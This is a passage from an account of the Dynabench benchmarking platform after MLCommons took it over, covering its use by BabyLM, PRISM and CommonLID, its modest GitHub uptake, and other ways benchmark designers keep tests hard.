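Three research projects outside DataPerf are examples of how people have used Dynabench since MLCommons took it over. BabyLM, a contest for small language models, used it as a leaderboard in 2023. PRISM, a study of what people want from chatbots, used it to run live conversations later that year. In 2025, volunteers labelled web pages on a modified version of it for CommonLID, a dataset for testing software that recognises languages. None of these projects asked people to fool a model in successive rounds, which is what Facebook AI built the platform for.

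### BabyLM: a leaderboard

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while modern language models train on thousands of times more. BabyLM tests how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Entrants in 2023 could train on 10 million or 100 million words, and a third track let them add other kinds of data, such as audio or pictures. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) count 162 models from 31 participants.

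BabyLM's organisers chose Dynabench because they wanted a "dynamic" leaderboard, meaning one that would accept new entries after the contest ended. BabyLM's tests stayed the same for everyone, whereas Facebook AI had used "dynamic" to mean that the tests kept changing in response to the models.

Entrants also ran those tests on their own computers and uploaded each model's answers. They had to provide a link to the model, so the organisers could check a result if they wanted to, but Dynabench did not run the models itself as it had under Dynaboard. It displayed the scores for each test and combined them:

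BabyLM score = 50% grammar tests + 30% language-understanding tasks + 20% MSGS

Most of the grammar tests present two nearly identical sentences, and the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. MSGS tests whether a model learns grammatical rules or superficial patterns. In one of its tasks, every training sentence with an adjective also contains the word "the", so a model could learn to look for either. The test sentences contain one without the other, which shows which of them the model learned.

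ELC-BERT, which won the 100-million-word track, scored 0.74 overall, compared with 0.71 for Llama 2, a far larger Meta model trained on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Without the MSGS test, on which ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26, Llama 2 would have come out slightly ahead. Dynabench let users set their own weights, as Dynaboard had, which is useful when one component can change the ranking.

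The organisers worried that entrants would tune their models to the tests, so they kept MSGS and some of the grammar tests secret until two weeks before the deadline. This makes overfitting harder with almost no extra work, since nobody has to write new examples during the contest.

Warstadt and colleagues promised that the leaderboard would accept submissions "indefinitely". It is unclear whether it still does, but BabyLM soon moved to another platform. In their April 2024 call for papers, *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues still planned to use Dynabench. But Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024), reporting the results in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, described a submission form on OpenReview, a site that conferences use to manage papers.

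The next edition added an optional leaderboard on Hugging Face. According to the call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), it would stay open after the deadline so that later work could build on the entries. Dynabench had originally been chosen for that purpose. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) required competitors to upload to the Hugging Face leaderboard.

The organisers gave no reason for the switch in any of these papers, but they knew the platform. Adina Williams, who had chaired the first Dynabench working group with Kiela, helped organise both the 2023 and 2024 contests.

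### PRISM: live conversations

PRISM needed much more from Dynabench. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38, to study how people's backgrounds and values affect which chatbot answers they prefer. Their paper, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2024.

Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model. Most then had up to six conversations on Dynabench: two on any subject, two on something related to their values, and two on something controversial in their community.

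In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening message, received answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at a time for the participant to rate. At the end, the participant scored qualities such as factual accuracy and fluency, and described what an ideal exchange would have been like.

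Between 22 November and 22 December 2023, Kirk and colleagues collected 68,371 rated answers from 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so paying 1,500 people would cost about £15,750 before fees.

For the PRISM project, MLCommons' engineers had to connect Dynabench to the language models, add rating scales and build a chat interface. In MLCommons' *Introducing PRISM*, the engineer Juan Ciro recalls that the team had to rebuild some of the platform's basic parts because so many people were using it at once. The page lists Meta's "Dynabench Grants" among the project's funders, alongside a Microsoft research programme, so Meta was still helping to pay for work on the platform after giving it up.

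PRISM kept more of the original Dynabench than BabyLM did, because people wrote freely to live models. But participants were not looking for mistakes. Even in the controversial conversations, Kirk and colleagues wanted to record disagreement between people. Many of the questions, such as those about abortion, had no correct answer for a second person to confirm, so a validated model error rate would make no sense for them.

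Participants on average rated GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, below Zephyr-7B, a much smaller one, which surprised Rafael Mosquera, another MLCommons engineer. An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed this preference. The result does not mean that Zephyr was more capable, because the researchers had told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, and most of the conversations were about values or controversies.

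MLCommons said that HELP-MED, another project led by the University of Oxford, was already using the new features developed for PRISM to study how people use language models to find medical knowledge.

### CommonLID: labelling text

Developers building a language model for Shona, for example, need to find text in Shona, so they use language-identification software to sort web pages. This software often fails on messy text or on languages with little training data. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test set of real web text in 109 languages and language varieties to measure these failures. Much of the text came from Common Crawl, so the project also fitted the data-centric group's aim of improving that collection.

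The team modified the latest version of Dynabench's code for the work. Volunteers registered, chose a language and received documents that existing software had identified as written in that language. They highlighted the lines that actually were, and marked any other languages they recognised. The platform had a leaderboard here too, but it ranked volunteers by how many documents they had labelled. Anyone who labelled at least 100 could become an author of the paper, and five people labelled more than 2,000. Annotation for this version of the dataset ended on 25 November 2025.

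The volunteers had no model to beat, and the team chose documents in almost the opposite way to adversarial collection. If the existing tools had failed to recognise a text as Shona, for example, it was unlikely to reach a Shona speaker, yet such failures are what adversarial collection is mainly meant to find. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but argue that volunteers could not realistically have searched through random web pages for a rare language.

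Checking was also lighter than in Dynabench's original loop. Before the final cleaning, only 12.9% of the 523,154 labelled lines had labels from more than one person. Labellers disagreed on 3.2% of those lines, and more than half of the disagreements were between different kinds of Arabic. This low rate is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence for languages with only one volunteer.

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used the dataset to test eight popular tools. They found that none did well on every type of text, and that earlier tests had overestimated accuracy on web pages for many languages. Their test set was fixed, so a static benchmark can still be very informative if its examples are closer to real use than those in older tests.

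### How many people use the software

The three projects show that researchers can adapt Dynabench to very different work. They are weaker evidence that outsiders can do so on their own, because Mosquera is an author of all three papers, and PRISM and CommonLID needed custom code. Dynatask was meant to let task owners set up a project in minutes, but that only helps if the project resembles those the software already supports.

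MLCommons seems to have last given a clear count of Dynabench's users at the transfer in 2022, when it reported just over 1,800 registered users. There is no comparable recent figure for tasks either. Thrush and colleagues listed eight "selected" tasks in 2022, from hate speech to image labelling. BabyLM added three leaderboards in 2023, one for each track of a single contest.

The code repository gives a more recent, if indirect, measure. On GitHub, where MLCommons publishes its software, people can "star" a project to bookmark it or "fork" it to make their own copy. A copy of MLCommons' GitHub page from October 2025 gives these totals:

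| Project | Stars | Forks |
|---|---|---|
| Dynabench | 24 | 18 |
| ModelBench (safety tests) | 107 | 26 |
| Algorithmic Efficiency (faster training methods) | 400 | 74 |
| MLPerf Inference (speed of running models) | 1,476 | 581 |

Dynabench's MLCommons repository had 21 stars and 16 forks in January 2025, and it gained only three stars and two forks over about nine months. These numbers understate the project's reach because they leave out people who starred Facebook's old repository, and people who write examples on the website have no reason to visit GitHub. But they suggest that few developers were building on the code.

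Some work on Dynabench continued. The latest update in the October copy is dated October 10, when CommonLID was still collecting labels, and that project may be the reason for the update. It is uncertain whether dynabench.org itself still accepts examples or models in 2026.

Codabench, a general platform for scientific contests, is far busier than Dynabench. In its newsletter for 2025, Codabench reported 519 new public competitions and 31,608 new users, more than 17 times the number of people who had registered on Dynabench by 2022. By December it was receiving over 1,000 submissions a day. At that rate, it would receive as many submissions in under four hours as there were models in the 2023 BabyLM contest.

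The comparison is a little unfair, since Dynabench was meant for more specialised research, while Codabench hosts contests on subjects ranging from breast-cancer scans to tree species and is also used by students for coursework. Yet the two overlap more than they used to. Codabench replaced CodaLab, which had poorly suited the Roman numeral contest before DataPerf, and now lists "data-centric benchmarks" among its improvements. Someone planning a contest like DataPerf today therefore has less need for Dynabench than DataPerf's organisers had in 2022.

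### Other ways to keep a test hard

Benchmark designers still worry about saturation and about models being tuned to a known test, but they mostly deal with these problems in other ways. One of the simplest is to hide the test, which BabyLM has continued to do since leaving Dynabench. Its 2024 contest had a hidden test of world knowledge, and *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes a hidden test that the organisers announced shortly before the 2026 contest's deadline.

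A larger example is a NeurIPS 2026 contest, run on Codabench, on how well AI can represent people whom surveys rarely reach. According to SimulacraBench's *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data*, the organisers test entries on survey data from two United Nations agencies and the World Bank, covering about 40,000 people in 14 countries. The data is unreleased, so entrants cannot have trained on the answers.

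LiveBench, another benchmark, was designed to add new questions regularly, so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. On LMArena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. PRISM did something similar on Dynabench but collected much more information about the people voting.

Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 set of difficult questions from academic experts, comes closer to adversarial collection. Its organisers tried submitted questions on leading language models and screened out those the models could answer. That is essentially Dynabench's filter, but they used it to build a fixed test. They did not train a new model on the remaining questions and ask the experts to beat that one too. Benchmark makers still collect questions that current models get wrong, but the repeated loop that Kiela wanted seems to be rare among prominent benchmarks.

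Of the projects run on Dynabench since 2022, Adversarial Nibbler, the DataPerf challenge on unsafe images, probably stayed closest to the original method. Safety testing would have been a natural next use, as the data-centric group had suggested, because people who test models for dangerous behaviour routinely try to trick them.

MLCommons built AILuminate, a benchmark for the risks of AI systems, and keeps both it and ModelBench, its software for running safety tests, in repositories separate from Dynabench. This suggests that AILuminate does not run on Dynabench, although MLCommons could still have used Dynabench in preparing the test prompts. In October 2025, MLCommons also announced a benchmark that measures how well models withstand "jailbreaks", attempts to get around their safety rules. It was therefore still interested in adversarial testing, but none of the eight headlines on its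 news list from June to November that year mentions Dynabench.

### The argument against fixed tests

Kiela's criticism of static benchmarks has spread more widely than the Dynabench software. In July 2025, MLCommons still made this criticism on its data-centric group's page, in almost the same words Facebook AI had used on the original Dynabench page.

Reuse by people with no stake in Dynabench is better evidence than an organisation repeating the case for its own platform. The clearest example is Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts and data on global problems, which has used figures compiled by Kiela and colleagues to chart AI test scores against human performance. Readers can see AI approach or pass the human level on one benchmark after another without hearing of Dynabench.

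Kiela had used the figures to argue that benchmarks were saturating, whereas Our World in Data used them to illustrate how quickly AI was improving. Rising scores are consistent with both claims. The chart spread the evidence for saturation, but it may not have persuaded anyone to collect data dynamically.

It is also hard to know how much credit Dynabench deserves for today's distrust of fixed tests. Researchers could see scores reaching the ceiling on their own benchmarks and would probably have looked for alternatives anyway. BabyLM's organisers said they used hidden tests because of the risk of overfitting, an old concern in machine learning. CommonLID's team cited the Dynabench paper only for the software.

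### Why so few projects used the original method

MLCommons does not appear to have explained the pattern, so the reasons are mostly inferred, some on better evidence than others.

Cost may have put task owners off, since adversarial examples are more expensive than ordinary ones and owners had to pay for their own. There is no direct evidence of this, but the later projects fit the explanation fairly well. BabyLM needed no writers, CommonLID offered authorship instead of pay, and PRISM had outside grants. Mixed results on whether adversarial data improves training would have made the extra expense harder to justify.

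Finding writers may now be harder as well. In 2021, Facebook AI suggested Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, as one source of them. Mechanical Turk later announced that it would close on 30 September 2026. The closure comes too late to explain what happened before it, and researchers can also recruit elsewhere, such as through Prolific, which PRISM used.

The data-centric group made finding a sustainable source of money for the platform one of its goals. Meta's grants and the work on PRISM show that money could produce substantial improvements. Steadier funding may well have brought more projects, but MLCommons has not published a budget that would settle the question.

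The arrival of general-purpose chatbots probably mattered more. Dynabench needed major engineering work before it could host conversations with them. Its original design also assumed tasks with a clear right answer, such as deciding whether a review is positive. People now ask a single model for advice, code, stories and opinions, and two validators may reasonably disagree about whether an answer is a mistake. Uploading models has also become less practical. Twelve of PRISM's 21 models were available only through their companies' commercial services, so Dynabench could send them questions but could not run them on its own hardware. Dynaboard had needed to run models there to compare their speed and memory use fairly.

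BabyLM's organisers never said why they left Dynabench, but competition from other platforms is the best explanation. By 2026, they required entrants to put their models on Hugging Face, and it was convenient to have the leaderboard there too. Dynabench had little to offer BabyLM, which only needed somewhere to upload answers and display scores and had never used the adversarial loop, Dynabench's main advantage.
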